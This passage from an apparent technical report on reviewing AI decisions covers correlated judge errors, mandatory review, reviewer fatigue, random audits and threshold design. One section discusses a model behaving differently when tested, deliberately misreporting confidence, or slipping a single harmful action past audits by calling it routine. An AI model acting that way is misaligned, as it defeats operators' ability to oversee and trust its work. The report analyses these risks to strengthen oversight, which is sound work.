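Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of rating tasks, 84 in all. Three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same cases, and 96.0% of their verdicts matched JEV's wrong answer. About 50.3% would have matched if the errors had been independent. For more expensive models from the same companies, 94.8% of verdicts matched.

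Of 50 confident errors, one of these checkers would miss about 48, while a checker with independent errors would miss about 25. Combining the judges' votes did no better than the best single judge.

Some of these "errors" may be matters of taste. Several people had rated 72 of them, and the raters disagreed on 62. But the pattern also appears where answers are less subjective. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

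Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more with each other when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

A stronger checker is still useful for uncertain cases. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, but most of those errors were already below the confidence threshold. Before paying for a second model to check accepted outputs, an operator should run it on confident errors from past audits and count how many it catches.

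### Evidence from outside any model

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgment. Software can run a patch's tests, look up a citation in a court database, recalculate a total or compare a drug dose with a fixed limit. In the earlier example of the missing expense file, a program could compare the twelve files the task requires with the files the agent opened.

Such a check catches errors equally well whether the model was confident or hesitant. It usually takes little effort to run, but it can take a lot to write, and it finds only the problems its author thought of. A patch can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, and a real citation may not support the claim attached to it. With the healthcare agents, the rules that caught many missed escalations failed on paraphrases of their trigger phrases.

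Requiring a reviewing model to produce evidence is a weaker version of this. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared an AI reviewer that could freely overrule another model's proposals with one that needed evidence to do so. On 96 planning tasks, the restriction raised the share of optimal results by 6.3 points for a Qwen model and lowered it by 2.1 points for a Mistral model. Making the reviewer copy out a key figure before deciding also helped one model and hurt the other.

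### Review by consequence

If a wrong decision could do serious harm, the operator can require review regardless of the model's reported confidence. Such a rule might cover payments above a set amount, deletions, changes to a patient's medication or software releases to customers. Reviewers can then catch errors in these categories even when the model reports 100% confidence.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows why a model's own risk estimate is a poor basis for deciding which actions to escalate. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and had Claude Haiku score the risk of those that simple rules couldn't settle. The penalty was 1 point for an unnecessary escalation, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties, even a 2% chance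 that an action should be blocked justifies a review. Haiku's scores separated safe and dangerous actions so poorly that the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

Sorting by type of action is more predictable, but someone has to decide which types count as safe. When Turan had AI reviewers with three attitudes to risk label the 125 actions, the cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. People may disagree just as much, as the two radiologists did when they labeled dangerous answers. The categories should therefore be set out in a written policy, with an owner who updates it after incidents.

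Mandatory review takes the same effort whether or not the model is good at the task, so it works best for a small share of decisions. It also misses harm from actions that look ordinary, such as mislabeling a support ticket that reports a gas leak.

### How much can reviewers handle?

Every design so far sends work to people, who may check less carefully as the queue grows. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

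| Reviewer capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating every action is less safe than escalating about two thirds of them, because reviewing safe actions tires reviewers and makes them more likely to miss dangerous ones. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people. The exact percentages shouldn't guide a real system, but an operator should find out how many reviews its own reviewers can handle before they start missing errors, for example by mixing known errors into the queue.

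Sorting the review queue can also save reviewers' attention. Bachar and colleagues have the moderating model mark whether it lacks evidence or the policy doesn't cover the case. Senior reviewers get the cases with missing evidence, while policy gaps lead to a new rule that may settle many similar cases at once.

User studies suggest that even attentive reviewers miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants used the agent to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with this interface, but their accuracy hardly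 changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Participants in these studies knew they were supposed to look for errors. People who receive an output without a warning may check it less, especially if they know the system flags doubtful cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't compare flagged with unflagged outputs, so they didn't measure this effect. An operator can measure it by planting known errors in both kinds of output and comparing how many its staff find. Auditors shouldn't see the model's confidence or know whether an output passed the threshold, because that could make them check less too.

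### If a model reports differently when tested

A confidence threshold chosen on test cases is too lenient if the model reports its doubts more honestly in tests than in ordinary work. OpenAI's system card describes signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests, which makes good results on obvious tests less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that the model misstates its confidence. Operators can reduce the problem by grading a random sample of real work after the model has finished it, when there is no test to recognize.

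If the accepted error rate was 1% on the graded test cases but audits of live work find 3%, the live cases may be harder, or the model may behave differently when tested. Either way, the operator should raise the threshold and then investigate.

Random audits still work if a model misreports on purpose, as long as it can't predict which outputs people will check. The proof by Gibbs and colleagues covers this case because it allows decisions, confidence scores and errors to adapt to earlier audits in any way. A model that reported 100% confidence in every output would drive the threshold up until people reviewed most of its work. This would take a lot of reviewers' time, but the operator would notice.

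An audit is much weaker against a model that needs only one harmful action to succeed. If people audit 10% of accepted outputs, a single planted error has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Mandatory review of high-consequence actions and limits on what the model can do without approval protect better. Software should identify those actions from the command, the payment amount or the file involved, because a model that misreports its confidence could also describe a deletion as routine.

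### The case for keeping thresholds

Despite these weaknesses, using a confidence threshold to choose outputs for review is usually better than choosing them at random. When Li and colleagues fixed JEV's threshold at 0.9 in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs, it escalated 31.5% of them, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. About one in four escalated verdicts was wrong, compared with one in 50 accepted verdicts, so an hour of review would find about 12 times as many errors among the escalated pairs as among the accepted ones. The cascade was also 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, for 41% of the price.

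Thresholds on other signals can be just as efficient. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of doubt on 500 hard math questions. Sending the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to a person lowered Qwen3 235B's error rate from about 3% on all questions to about 1% on the rest. The identity from the start of this report implies that roughly a third of the errors still went unreviewed. The same method brought no gain for OpenAI's o3, so an operator who copied the rule from Qwen3 to o3 would have paid for reviews without any benefit.

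### A design for 10,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 500 wrong. These figures are invented, but similar to those in the better results above. Software first picks out 400 high-consequence decisions and sends them all to a person. A confidence threshold, which the operator set by applying the cautious rule to local examples, then escalates 1,600 of the other 9,600 and accepts 8,000. People audit a random 10% of the accepted decisions.

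| Group | Decisions | Wrong | Reviewed | Errors in reviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence, any confidence | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Other, below the threshold | 1,600 | 360 | 1,600 | 360 |
| Other, at or above the threshold | 8,000 | 120 | 800 | about 12 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 2,800 | about 392 |

People review 28% of the decisions, which contain about 78% of the errors. If they notice 80% of those errors, about 314 of the 500 total errors get corrected and 186 take effect. Without mandatory review, about 5 of the 20 high-consequence errors would have passed the threshold, assuming the same 25% escape rate as for other decisions.

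The audit is the only part of the design that measures errors among the 8,000 accepted decisions, which is a reason to keep it even though it takes 800 reviews to find about a dozen errors. With 12 errors in 800 reviews, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted decisions is below about 2.4%, if the auditors notice every error. If planted errors show that they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 3%.

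The operator should decide in advance what audit result will change the threshold. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 3% and the auditors are reliable. If the sample contains no more than 15 errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit. If it contains 16 or more, the operator raises the threshold until a new audit passes. With a true rate of 1.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in six.

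Over 20 working days, 2,800 reviews come to 140 a day. If reviewers start to miss more planted errors after 35 cases a day, the operator needs four reviewers. With only three, it would be better to lower the threshold slightly and record the extra risk than to let tired reviewers approve everything in the queue. The mandatory reviews should come first each day, while the reviewers are fresh.

When the provider updates the model, the operator can send all decisions to review until it has graded about 100 new examples of each type of work. It can then use those examples to choose new thresholds, and double the audit for the first month.
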